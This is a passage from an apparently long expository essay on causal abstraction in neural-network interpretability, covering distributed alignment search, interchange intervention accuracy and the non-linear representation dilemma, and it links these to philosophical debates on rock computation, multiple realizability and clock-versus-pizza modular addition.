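z₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂

Now z₁ equals x₁ and z₂ equals x₂. Copying z₁ from the source gives z = (1, 1), and rotating back gives neuron values of 0.60 and 1.28, so the network outputs "true", as predicted. We changed only the coordinates in which we describe the network.

A function that re-describes activation vectors like this is called an alignment map. It must be reversible, so that the new description keeps every detail and the experimenter can convert back to the network's own activations after an intervention. Geiger, Harding and Icard call the re-description a translation. Their necessary condition allows a translation followed by a grouping, which discards detail, and they call the combination abstraction-under-translation. In practice, the map usually reserves part of the space for whatever the simpler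 model's variables don't cover. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes one subspace for each variable of the simpler model and an extra one for activity that doesn't affect behavior.

### Distributed alignment search

In the tiny network we knew the right rotation from the weights. For larger networks, Geiger, Wu and colleagues find one by training, a method they call distributed alignment search (DAS). The researcher first chooses a high-level model, a layer and the number of dimensions to reserve for each variable. Training then repeats these steps:

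1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and rotate both activation vectors with the current rotation R.
2. Copy the coordinates reserved for the variable from the source vector into the base vector.
3. Rotate the result back and run the remaining layers.
4. Compare the network's output with what the high-level model gives after the same interchange, and adjust R to reduce the difference.

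Training changes only R, while the network's weights and the high-level model stay fixed. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the predicted answer. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is 0.11, and if it is 0.1, the loss is 2.30.

When DAS reserves a single dimension, its intervention is the same as patching along a direction d. DAS is trained to find a d where patching changes behavior as the causal model predicts, whereas a probe's direction is the one that best predicts the concept's labels.

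The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output the high-level model predicts. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) computes it on interventions held out of training, which matters because a flexible enough search can fit its training examples.

### What the search found in a trained equality network

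Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on the equality task. Each object was a random vector, and the networks were perfectly accurate even on objects they had never encountered. The researchers then tested three high-level models of how they did it. These are the best IIAs for the first layer, where guessing would give about 0.50:

| Variables in the high-level model | Learned rotation | Best grouping of neurons found by brute force |
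|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The researchers would have concluded that the network did not use the circuit if they had not tried rotation, which gave a perfect match in a network with 16 neurons per layer. In that network's second layer, the best score for the two-pair model was only 0.57, so a rotation could recover the two judgments from the first layer but not from the second.

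These scores could overstate the match, because they come from the data used to train the rotations and each is the best of three attempts. Two controls make that less likely. The same search found nothing when the variable was the identity of the first object, and it couldn't raise IIA in small networks with random weights. But IIA did rise above chance in random networks whose hidden layers were far larger than their 16-number input, because the search had more accidental structure to exploit.

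The researchers also tested whether the state for "the first pair matches" was a record of the two objects, from which later layers worked out the answer. They trained a second rotation inside the part of the space reserved for the relation, to try to isolate the first object's identity. The best score was 0.51, so the network had apparently kept the relation and discarded the objects' identities.

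### Language models

The same test gave the opposite result for the language model BERT. Geiger, Wu and colleagues used a version trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car", but negation reverses such implications. The high-level model had one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the differing word in the first sentence implies the one in the second. DAS found a perfect match for this model in BERT's ninth layer, using 256 dimensions for each variable.

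But the second rotation split the supposed implication variable into the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The state that seemed to represent "taxi implies car" actually recorded "taxi" and "car". Copying both words from another input also copies the relation between them, so the interventions had the predicted effects even though the label was wrong. A perfect IIA is therefore not enough to establish what a state represents. The researcher also has to test whether the state consists of parts that the high-level model leaves out.

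Sometimes the search finds nothing. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, a direction that revealed whether a digit had received a carry did not control the answer. The carry might have occupied several dimensions, so the researchers ran a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to use. On held-out problems, swapping the carry produced the exact predicted answer 1.6% of the time in one version of the model and 12.5% in another. The scores were about as low on the problems used to choose between runs. This is evidence against a carry variable that a rotation can isolate at the chosen layer and position, though the model may still have one elsewhere.

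### What an accuracy below 100% means

Large networks rarely match a simple model exactly, so *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes interpretability research on large language models as aiming for approximate causal abstraction. To determine how close an approximation is, researchers must choose how to measure the difference between two high-level states, which interventions to consider and how much probability to assign each, and how to summarize the differences. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) scores each output as right or wrong and averages the scores. If it reported the largest difference instead, a single wrong output would produce the worst possible score.

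An average can obscure why some swaps fail. In the hand-built network, suppose a researcher matches B₂ to h₃ alone and overlooks h₄. h₃ is active only when the first face smiles and the second frowns, while h₄ covers the reverse case. If all 16 inputs are equally common as base and source, swapping h₃ gives the predicted answer in 11 of 16 cases, an IIA of 69%. Swapping a neuron with no effect would score 50%, because the base and source agree about B₂ half the time. The network matches the circuit perfectly, so the missing 31% comes entirely from the alignment.

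In other cases, the problem lies in the high-level model. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained the language model GPT-2-small to evaluate statements of the form "(p and q) or r", where p, q and r each concern whether two symbols are the same. Their first high-level model had only one variable, the final answer. DAS found an almost perfect match for this variable at the last position, as expected, but also a weaker match, with an IIA of about 0.78, at an earlier position.

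To explain this score, they linked two inputs whenever swaps between them worked in both directions, then looked for large sets in which nearly all pairs were linked. The inputs fell into two sets, one where "p and q" was false, so the answer was the same as r, and one where "p and q" was true. Swaps worked well within each set and badly between them, which suggests that the earlier position stores r rather than the answer. The arithmetic fits this. If p, q and r are each true half the time and the position stores only r, swaps would fail when r is false in the source and the two inputs differ on "p and q". That happens in 3 cases out of 16, which gives an IIA of 81%.

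When Li and colleagues added "p and q" to the high-level model as a separate variable, DAS found an almost perfect match for it at another position. The score of 0.78 had come from a state that behaved exactly like the final answer on most inputs but represented something else. The equivalent for a claim about deception would be a direction that works whenever deceiving and breaking a rule coincide.

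Exceptions can also be mistakes by the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that matches the equality circuit except that it treats one unequal pair as equal. We could say that the network misrepresents this pair, or we could write the exception into B₁, which would raise the IIA to 100% but leave no mistake to explain. They think the simpler circuit may explain more, especially if a larger system treats the network's answer as an error and corrects it. Harding's third criterion requires that misrepresentation be possible, but a researcher who always revised the high-level model until it fitted perfectly would never find any.

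### How the scheme compares with Nagel's

Geiger, Harding and Icard's scheme has much in common with Nagel's, though they do not discuss him. The translation τ resembles a set of bridge laws, since "B₁ is 1 if and only if h₁ equals h₂" connects a term about shapes with quantities inside the network. The condition that both routes lead to the same state resembles derivability. In the hand-built network it amounts to a real derivation, because the table of four cases follows from the weights and yields the circuit's answer for every interchange.

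The condition is stricter than Nagel's in one respect, because it covers what would happen under interventions. It would rule out the accidental match between heat and red paint, because translating "paint the container red" as "heat the gas" gives false predictions about the pressure.

The condition would also expose the flaw in the coding assistant that could accept a conclusion because it was very confident in one premise, even though it didn't believe the other. In a causal model of ordinary inference, the conclusion would be true only if both premises are, so every swap after which the assistant accepted the conclusion on the strength of one premise would lower the IIA.

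The comparison with Nagel fails in other respects because causal abstraction matches causal models, not theories with laws. The gas law covers every ideal gas, but the equality circuit describes how one network handles one task. Another network trained on the same task may need a different rotation, and finding a match in both would not by itself establish a law about how networks represent sameness.

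Researchers also rarely derive the circuit's behavior from a trained network's weights. They usually test a sample of interventions, so even an IIA of 100% is more like checking the coding assistant's inferences on a thousand prompts than finding the equation behind them.

Nagel wanted bridge laws to have support beyond the result they were introduced to derive. DAS, however, chooses its translation because it makes the simpler model's predictions correct. Success on new inputs and on interventions held out of training provides some independent support, but how much depends on the range of translations the search allowed. If the search is limited to rotations, a wrong model has little room to fit by accident unless the network is very large compared with its input. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any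 network can be matched to any algorithm if the alignment map is unrestricted.

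## Why unrestricted mappings prove too much

Philosophers encountered unrestricted mappings decades before interpretability researchers did, while debating what it takes for a physical object to run a program. Many of them held that having a mind means running the right program. If every object runs every program under some mapping, this view implies that rocks have minds.

### Rocks and walls that compute

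The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives the example of a rock warming in the morning sun. Its temperature rises from T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. Suppose a simple program alternates between two states, 0 and 1. If we map T and T+2 to 0, and T+1 and T+3 to 1, the rock goes through 0, 1, 0, 1, just as the program does.

Hilary Putnam gave a general proof of this kind in 1988, which Chalmers sets out step by step in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). Putnam argued that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total state twice, because radiation from outside keeps changing it. If a rock's states in successive minutes between 12:00 and 12:07 are s₁ to s₇, we can match them to a program that goes through the states ABABABA by mapping s₁, s₃, s₅ and s₇ to A, and s₂, s₄ and s₆ to B. The same method works for any other sequence.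 Shagrir recounts that John Searle similarly argued that the wall behind him was implementing the word processor WordStar.

### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers objects that Putnam matched only one run of the program. A program also determines what would happen from states it doesn't reach on that run. To implement the program, an object must go on to a state that maps to the program's next state whenever it is in a state that maps to A, however it got there. The rock doesn't do this reliably, since at temperature T in the evening it would cool down instead of warming up.

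This requirement is easy to meet. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which reliably goes through a fixed sequence of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Suppose also that the program alternates between A and B if it starts in A, and between C and D if it starts in C. We map the clock's successive states to A, B, A, B and so on when the dial is at 1, and to C, D, C, D and so on when it is at 2. If someone had set the dial to 2, the rock would have alternated between C and D as the program requires, so it meets the requirement even for states that never occur.

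Programs that take inputs are harder to match, but Chalmers shows that an object can match one if it has a dial, keeps a record of all past inputs and gives the right outputs. Suppose one device answers 0 to every number, and another tests whether the number is prime and then answers 0 either way. If the simple device records its inputs, we can work out which state the prime tester would be in after those inputs and map the record to that state. The simple device then counts as a prime tester, although all the testing happens in the mapping.

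Chalmers's solution is to require structured states, in which each state of the program is a list of components, like the cells of a computer's memory. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the object. The components must also vary independently, and the object must respond correctly to every combination of their values. Chalmers argues that very few objects meet these conditions for a complex program.

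Bishop (2002) replied in *Counterfactuals cannot count* by defending a weaker claim than Putnam's. He argued that over a finite time, every open system implements the trace of a program's run, meaning the states the program actually goes through. Chalmers would answer that a trace is not enough. Causal abstraction also requires more than a trace, because an interchange intervention tests what a network would do in a state it didn't reach by itself.

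But causal abstraction relaxes Chalmers's demand for separate regions, because the parts need to be separate only after an alignment map has re-described the activations. How much it relaxes this demand depends on which maps researchers allow.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Sutter and colleagues proved that allowing every reversible map concedes everything. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe the result as an even stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones. The theorem concerns a neural network and an algorithm written as a causal model, like the equality circuit. It states that some alignment map makes the network respond to every interchange intervention as the algorithm predicts, if five assumptions hold:

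1. One could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, for each possible answer, there is some activation vector that would make the network give that answer.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. It has a neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in an order that fits the algorithm's steps, and at least one spare neuron in each layer.
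5. The network answers every input correctly.

The theorem covers every algorithm that gives the right answers on the network's own task and is small enough to fit in the network. It doesn't show that an equality-testing network implements a chess program, because that program solves a different task.

Although networks often discard information, Sutter and colleagues prove that a language model with the standard transformer design almost certainly satisfies the second assumption before training, if its numbers have unlimited precision. They also ran a trained equality network on 1.28 million random inputs, repeated this ten times, and never found two inputs with the same activations. The third assumption can fail for language models whose last layer is too narrow to make every word the top choice, though this seems to be rare in practice.

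### Why the theorem holds

The equality circuit has 16 possible inputs, which we number from 1 to 16 in any order. We suppose that one layer of the network has three neurons. Since each input has a different activation vector, we can define a map that sends the vector for input 5 to (5, 5, 5), the vector for input 12 to (12, 12, 12), and so on. We assign the first coordinate to B₁ (whether the shapes match) and the second to B₂ (whether the faces match), and leave the third unused. Each coordinate identifies the input, so we can look up B₁ or B₂ in a table.

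Let input 5 be a circle, a square and two smiles, so that B₁ is 0 and B₂ is 1. Let input 12 be two circles, a smile and a frown, so that B₂ is 0. Copying the second coordinate from input 12 into the vector for input 5 gives (5, 12, 5), which no input produces. Both variables are now 0, so the circuit predicts the answer "same relation". To make the network give the same answer, we choose an unused activation vector from which the later layers output "same relation", and define the map so that (5, 12, 5) maps back to that vector. The third assumption guarantees that such a vector exists. Small enough changes to it leave the output unchanged, so infinitely many vectors would work.

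The three coordinates have 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 possible combinations, of which only 16 come from real inputs. Once we choose a vector for each of the other 4,080, every interchange intervention succeeds, so IIA is 100%. The full proof applies this idea layer by layer and covers infinitely many inputs.

In this construction, the network only records the input and is able to give each answer. The mapping does the comparing, much as a mapping did the testing for Chalmers's imaginary prime tester, though Sutter and colleagues don't draw this parallel. Such a mapping meets two of the requirements proposed at the outset. It meets the requirement of use because changing a variable changes the network's behavior as the theory predicts, and the requirement of isolation because the other variable stays the same. So neither requirement can replace the requirement that the mapping be simple.

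### Matching untrained networks

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, and Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. They therefore tried to train alignment maps on real networks and measured IIA on held-out interventions. Some maps were linear, and others were reversible neural networks, which the researchers could make more powerful by adding or widening layers.

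Where a trained equality network appears to keep the two judgments depends on the maps used. Linear maps matched the two-pair circuit much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which alone would suggest that the judgments are kept in the early layers. But powerful non-linear maps matched it almost perfectly in every layer. The most powerful maps scored over 80% even on networks with random weights, where guessing would score about 50%.

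The researchers then studied Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies from many stages of training. In the test sentences, two friends, such as Juana and Kristi, find something, and then Kristi gives it to someone. The model should complete the sentence with "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses a single variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, and then outputs the other name.

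Non-linear maps matched this algorithm to untrained models of every size with an IIA of 100%. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the maps also matched the algorithm to them after training, though less accurately than before. The researchers suspect that late in training the activations of small models become too similar for a map to separate easily. The theorem does not cover these results, because it assumes that the network can do the task.

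Training did affect how complex the map had to be. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers was nearly perfect at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training progressed. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own accuracy.

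### The algorithm that the maps failed to fit

Even the powerful maps failed for one algorithm for the equality task, which stores the identity of the first object and compares it with the second only when computing the answer. IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of map, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists.

Sutter and colleagues attribute this result to their maps not being powerful enough. When trained on 1.28 million examples, the maps did not exceed 55% IIA even on those examples. When trained on only 1,000, a map reached over 99% on them, so it could fit a small number of arbitrary cases but not a large number.

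The network had also made the objects' identities hard to recover. Among the raw inputs, the closest pair that agreed on both relations was about twice as close as the closest pair that did not. By the third layer, it was about 45 times as close. The network had moved inputs that differed only in which objects they contained closer together, so a map has to separate them to recover the first object.

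Geiger, Harding and Icard remark that Sutter and colleagues found the required maps strikingly difficult to learn. That is true for this algorithm, but training found nearly perfect maps for the two-pair circuit and the name task. The failure on this algorithm shows that researchers can still use non-linear maps of limited size to tell some algorithms apart.

### Several algorithms for one network

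A match also doesn't rule out rival explanations. According to Sutter and colleagues, Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several algorithms can match the same network, and that one algorithm can match different parts of that network.

Some of these matches are compatible. A circuit with a variable for each pair and a circuit with a variable for the first pair alone can both be correct, because the second just leaves out a detail. Others conflict. Suppose a network sees three pairs of objects and must answer "yes" if the middle pair matches and at least one outer pair does too. Two algorithms give the right answer for every input:

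- **Middle first.** One variable records whether the middle pair matches, and the other whether at least one outer pair does. The answer is "yes" if both are true.
- **Two combinations.** One variable records whether the first and middle pairs both match, and the other whether the middle and last pairs both do. The answer is "yes" if either is true.

Interventions can distinguish the two algorithms. Suppose only the middle pair matches in the base input and only the first pair matches in the source input. In the middle-first algorithm, copying the value of the outer-pairs variable from the source to the base changes the answer from "no" to "yes". In the two-combinations algorithm, both variables are false for both inputs, so no swap changes the answer.

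Sutter and colleagues trained networks to use one of these algorithms and then tested for both. With linear maps, the trained algorithm scored about 100%, while the other scored about 75% in one experiment and 65% in the reverse one. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored nearly 100% in both experiments, so the scores no longer showed which algorithm the network had been trained to use.

### Which maps to allow

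The experiment with two algorithms is good evidence for allowing only linear maps, because the right answer was known in advance. But Sutter and colleagues had trained the networks to keep each variable in its own set of neurons, so linear maps were certain to find them. A network trained without that constraint may store a variable non-linearly, as the onion code shows. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, but most researchers look only for linear variables, which weakens this evidence. In neuroscience, some researchers consider arbitrary linear maps too permissive and others too restrictive.

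Linear maps may also perform part of the computation themselves, since their IIA in the Pythia experiments sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues advise restricting the search to linear maps only if there is independent reason to think that the network encodes the relevant features linearly.

Another option is to allow any map but penalize complexity. Philosophers have proposed something similar for physical computers. On one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a mapping is better if a shorter program can turn the physical description into the computational one. The table of 4,080 arbitrary choices would do badly by this standard. The Pythia results also support penalizing complexity, because the complexity of the map reflected what the model had learned, while the accuracy of the most powerful map did not.

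It is hard to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map. If a linear map scores 90% and a four-layer map scores 99%, the theory of causal abstraction doesn't determine which better describes the network. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and point out that researchers never settled the same dispute over probes. Researchers can avoid part of the problem by running the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If they can map a "deception" variable onto both networks equally well, that success isn't evidence that the model learned to represent deception.

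Some philosophers would rule out artificial mappings by requiring that the states a mapping picks out be natural. "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" looks like an arbitrary collection, whereas "above 300 K" does not. Chalmers doubts that there is an objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support this requirement. If having a mind is an objective matter, it can't depend on which collections of states seem natural to us.

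Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini's robust mapping account (2024) offers a more precise test. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a physical state must be exactly as informative about the rest of the computation as the computational state it maps to. The warming rock fails because its temperature reveals how far the sequence has progressed, while the state 0 alone does not. The map in the 16-input example would also fail, because the coordinate reserved for B₁ identifies the entire input and so reveals B₂ and the answer. Applying the test to neural networks goes beyond the encyclopedia's example, but researchers can already run a similar check. Geiger, Wu and colleagues did so by looking for the first object's identity inside the state for "the first pair matches".

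An independent theory of content might also help. If we already knew what a network's internal states represent, we could reject any map that assigned them a different meaning. But many theories derive a state's content from its causal role, and we use the alignment map to identify that role. Using content to choose the map would then be circular, so the content must come at least partly from something else. Yetman's condition that the information enable robust behavior would exclude the untrained Pythia models, which cannot do the task. It's less clear that the condition would exclude an artificial map of a network that can do the task. A theory that can't settle whether a frog's brain represents food or small moving objects also may not settle which of two similar algorithms a network uses.

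Generalization to new inputs is the most practical test, but how much it shows depends on how new the inputs are. The equality experiments used random vectors, so practically every test input was new, and the maps still scored over 80% on random networks. In the main Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new but contained names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, even complex maps failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, a non-linear map still scored perfectly and a linear one scored reasonably high.

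This test distinguished the trained model from the untrained one, which accuracy on familiar names had not done. It did not show whether the trained model's code was linear, and both maps might have failed under a harder change of inputs. Researchers also have to decide which changes an algorithm should be able to handle. New names are an obvious choice for this task, but for deception the choice would depend on how they define it.

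### Minimal implementation and good explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but still define implementation without restricting the maps. On their view, any reversible re-description followed by a grouping is enough for a network to implement an algorithm in a minimal sense. They hold that causal explanation is about control and what would happen if things were different. Even an artificial map gives perfect control over everything the algorithm describes, and it lets an experimenter change one variable without disturbing the others. They suggest reading the theorem's proof as a recipe for such control, though often an impractical one.

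Many people feel that a network matched in this way doesn't really implement the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard reply that this intuition is about what makes a good explanation, and that a claim of implementation may be true yet explain very little. They think the minimal notion provides about as much as we could ask for if we only wanted to explain one precisely defined behavior of one network at one moment.

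We almost always want more than that. Researchers see a small sample of a system's behavior and want to know what it will do in other cases. They may also want to predict how it will change with further training. A task such as summarizing a text is open-ended, so no list of test cases covers it completely.

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with a child who can judge whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If the child is using the equality circuit and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we would expect the child to succeed with shapes and arrows too, because the child only has to apply the comparison that worked for faces to the arrows. If the child failed, we would conclude that the state we had called "sameness" represented, at best, sameness within a limited domain.

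An algorithm predicts a system's success on new cases only if the system represents those cases with the same variables. This is likely when the variables are stored in a form native to the system, but unlikely when the map consists of arbitrary choices. The table for the 16 inputs, for example, has no entry for an arrow. Geiger, Harding and Icard think this may partly justify the focus on linear maps, but they expect researchers to need more complex maps too. They suggest that the right restrictions will depend on the task and on whether the system is a brain or an artificial network, and that finding them will require understanding how each system learns.

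Their position keeps the definition of implementation simple, but the minimal notion conveys little. Under the theorem's assumptions, every network that solves the equality task implements every algorithm for it that fits. So saying that such a network implements the two-pair circuit in the minimal sense adds nothing to saying that it solves the task. Claims about representation that rest only on causal roles found with unrestricted maps have the same problem, and Geiger, Harding and Icard agree that such roles are not enough to predict unobserved behavior.

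## Multiple realizability: one concept in many physical forms

A finding about how one network represents deception applies to other networks and to new inputs only if the concept takes the same form there. Philosophers of mind have debated a similar problem since 1967, when Hilary Putnam pointed out that humans, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain although their nervous systems are very different. He thought they almost certainly do not share a single physical state that occurs when, and only when, they are in pain.

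Putnam's argument supported functionalism, which defines a mental state by its causes and effects. On this view, pain is whatever state results from injury and makes a creature cry out, protect the injured part and want relief. A lower-level state that plays this role is a realizer of pain. Pain is multiply realizable if different states can play the role, just as a spring-loaded bar and a sticky board can both serve as mousetraps.

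### Fodor's argument against reduction

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, used multiple realizability to argue that economics and psychology will probably never reduce to physics, even if everything they describe is physical. Fodor understood reduction much as Nagel did, and the argument has four steps:

1. Suppose economics has a law that S₁ events bring about S₂ events. Reducing it takes a physical law that P₁ events bring about P₂ events, and two bridge laws: an event is S₁ if and only if it is P₁, and S₂ if and only if it is P₂. All four must be kinds, meaning categories that appear in the laws of a science.
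2. The kinds of economics have very different physical realizers. People can pay with strings of wampum beads, with dollar bills or by signing a check.
3. One could list every realizer and state that an event is a payment if and only if it is P₁ or P₂ or … or Pₙ. But the list is not a physical kind, so this statement is not a law.
4. Economics therefore does not reduce to physics, and psychology probably does not reduce to neuroscience, for the same reason.

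The third step relies on the idea that a true description need not pick out a kind. Many objects have traveled to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, but no science has a law about such journeys. Joining two kinds with "or" doesn't produce a third kind either. It is a law that sunlight makes green plants produce carbohydrates, and another that friction causes heat. Fodor denies that there is a further law that "sunlight on green plants or friction" causes "carbohydrate production or heat."

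Fodor's argument allows that minds and markets are entirely physical. Each payment is a physical event, and physics can explain how it happened, but Fodor claimed that physics has no single category that covers all payments and nothing else. He also expected computers to supply examples. If a machine without neurons can have a psychological state, then no category of neuroscience covers every instance of that state.

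The argument also explains how laws of psychology can have exceptions when the laws of basic physics have none. For example, an everyday generalization is that people who believe a colleague has missed a bug, and want the colleague to know, will mention it. If one of the many physical states that can realize the belief doesn't lead to any of the states that produce speech, the generalization will have an exception. The lower-level science can explain this exception without any of its own laws failing.

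Critics have questioned the requirement that bridge laws connect kinds to kinds. Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, imagines a higher-level law with two sorts of realizers, where a different lower-level law explains each sort of case. This reduces the higher-level law in the sense that nothing about it remains unexplained, but not in the sense of giving it a uniform explanation. Block thinks little depends on how we use the word "reduction", and that Fodor still has to explain why a mixed list of realizers is defective.

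### Jade and projectibility

*Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (Kim, 1992) offers such a reason and then uses it against Fodor. Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look alike but have different molecular structures. If people examined millions of pieces of jade and found them all green, this would seem to be excellent evidence that jade is green. But if every piece turned out to be jadeite, they would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green and none about nephrite.

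A kind is projectible with respect to a property if finding the property in observed instances gives good reason to expect it in unobserved ones. Jadeite is projectible with respect to color, but jade is not. Block uses a medical example to show the problem with treating mixed categories like jade as projectible. Suppose doctors have records of 50,000 people with arthritis, and ibuprofen helped all of them. Each of them also belongs to the category "has arthritis or lupus". If we could project from the records to that whole category, we would have evidence that ibuprofen helps people with lupus, although the records contain no information about lupus.

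Kim's objection applies only when the members of a category are too dissimilar, not whenever the category can be described with "or". Every emerald is either African or non-African, yet we may project from African emeralds to the rest because we have reason to think that the two groups are alike in the relevant ways.

According to Kim, pain has the same defect if it is multiply realizable. Suppose one state realizes pain in humans, another in reptiles and a third in Martians. If Fodor is right that these three states have too little in common to form a kind, then pain is not a kind either, since it occurs exactly when one of the three does. Experiments might show that sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious. That regularity holds because of how human brains work, so it gives us no reason to expect the same in Martians. Kim concludes that there would be no general science of pain,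 only separate sciences of human, reptilian and Martian pain.

Fodor's 1974 paper contains the start of a reply. Any two things, however physically different, share countless properties, and some of these may support laws. McClamrock, in *Emergence Unscathed*, also rejects Kim's conclusion that multiple realizability disqualifies psychological kinds as scientific ones. Whether we can project a generalization about pain to Martians depends largely on which generalization it is. Martians in pain will want relief, because wanting relief is part of the role that defines pain. We need some other reason to expect them to become anxious, since anxiety is not part of the definition.

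Training rewards a neural network for correct outputs, whatever mechanism produces them, so networks with different mechanisms should behave alike on inputs similar to their training examples. Training gives much less reason to expect them to behave alike on other inputs.

### One type of system at a time

Kim's alternative is to restrict each bridge law to one type of structure. Instead of equating pain everywhere with one physical state, a restricted law takes this form:

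If a system has structure S, it is in pain if and only if it is in state P.

Humans, reptiles and Martians would each have their own version, with a different state for P. Kim calls this local reduction and notes that Fodor seems to accept it under the name "local explanation". David Lewis had made a similar point with a lottery. "The winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" contradict each other unless we add "this week" to one and "last week" to the other.

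Even temperature, the standard example of a successful reduction, can only be reduced with restrictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* notes that temperature can be identified with the mean kinetic energy of molecules in gases. Solids need a different formula because their molecules can only vibrate within a lattice, and a vacuum can have a temperature without containing any molecules. These differences did not lead physicists to give up the reduction or the concept of temperature.

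Local reduction leaves open what all pains have in common. Kim answers that they share the role that defines pain, and perhaps nothing else. In that case "pain", like "jade", might be a useful concept that doesn't correspond to a single property in nature. Fodor was not persuaded, and in 1997 he still held that psychological states are multiply realized and that this refutes reductionism "once and for all" (quoted in Polger and Shapiro, *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*).

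The restricted laws could also become very narrow. Injury, learning and development change brains, so the state that realizes pain may differ between two people, or in one person at different times. Kim replies that each creature would still have some structure that determines its mental states, but concedes that research might not be worthwhile in that case. Human neuroscience depends on the fortunate fact that human brains are much alike.

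A probe direction for one layer of one network is a very local bridge law in Kim's sense, though Kim does not discuss networks. It may be a good one, but it is evidence about a second network only if the two networks are alike in whatever makes the probe work, and researchers have to check whether they are.

### How common are real cases?

Fodor and Kim both start from the assumption that psychological kinds have very different realizers. Polger and Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), doubt it, and propose four criteria for a real case. Things of types A and B are multiple realizers of some kind if:

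- one science or system of classification puts A and B in the same kind;
- another puts them in different kinds;
- the features that separate them in the second classification are among those that unite them in the first;
- the difference between A and B is more than the ordinary variation found within a kind.

Two corkscrews with handles of different colors fail the third criterion, because color has nothing to do with removing corks. Two corkscrews whose handles differ slightly in length fail the fourth. A corkscrew that lifts the cork with a lever and a device that forces it out with compressed gas would be better candidates, because they remove the cork by different means. Polger and Shapiro summarize the requirement by saying that realizers must be "differently the same".

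Many famous examples look weaker by this standard. The compound eyes of insects and the camera-like eyes of humans both detect light with pigments, so on a coarse description they do the same thing in the same way. They respond to different ranges of light, so on a finer description they do different things in different ways. Neither description shows them doing the same thing in different ways. In one experiment, researchers rerouted the visual nerves of ferret embryos to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The animals could see afterwards, but worse than normal ferrets, so it is doubtful that the new tissue realized the same capacity.

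In 1999, William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued that philosophers often describe mental states coarsely, which makes humans and octopuses seem alike, but describe brain states finely, which makes them seem different. The mismatch tends to disappear when philosophers describe mental states and brain states in the same amount of detail.

Some evidence does support multiple realizability. Ken Aizawa describes cases in which one difference compensates for another, leaving the higher-level property exactly the same. For example, the pressure of a gas is p = (2/3)NE/V, so half as many molecules with twice the mean energy produce the same pressure in the same box. Carrie Figdor points to brain-imaging studies in which different people, or one person on different occasions, use different brain areas for the same task. Polger and Shapiro conclude only that natural cases are relatively uncommon,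 and they allow that psychological processes might turn out to be abstract computations that many materials could carry out.

### Clock and pizza

Small neural networks that perform modular addition provide a test case that researchers can examine in full. Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by some number n. On a 12-hour clock, n is 12, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 2.

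Trained networks often place the numbers around a circle, as on a clock face. The number a goes to the point

(cos(2πa/n), sin(2πa/n))

For n = 12, neighboring numbers are 30 degrees apart, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that a network could add the two angles. This gives 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, the position of 2. Researchers now call this method the clock. It requires the network to multiply numbers from the two inputs, since

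cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

In the same year, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described networks that instead take the average of the two points, which usually lies inside the circle. For 9 and 5, the average is (−0.43, −0.25), halfway out from the center at an angle of 210 degrees. For 1 and 1, which also sum to 2, the average is on the circle at 30 degrees. The two averages are on the same line through the center, on opposite sides. Each answer has its own line, so the network can work out the sum from the pair of opposite pizza slices that the average falls in.

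A simple way to read the answer is to measure how far the average lies along each line and ignore the sign. Along the line for 2, the pair 9 and 5 scores −0.5 and the pair 1 and 1 scores 1, so ignoring the sign gives 0.5 and 1. Zhong and colleagues note that real networks seldom do exactly this, but the pizza method does need absolute values in some form. A network can easily compute these because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so the pizza method avoids the multiplication that the clock requires.

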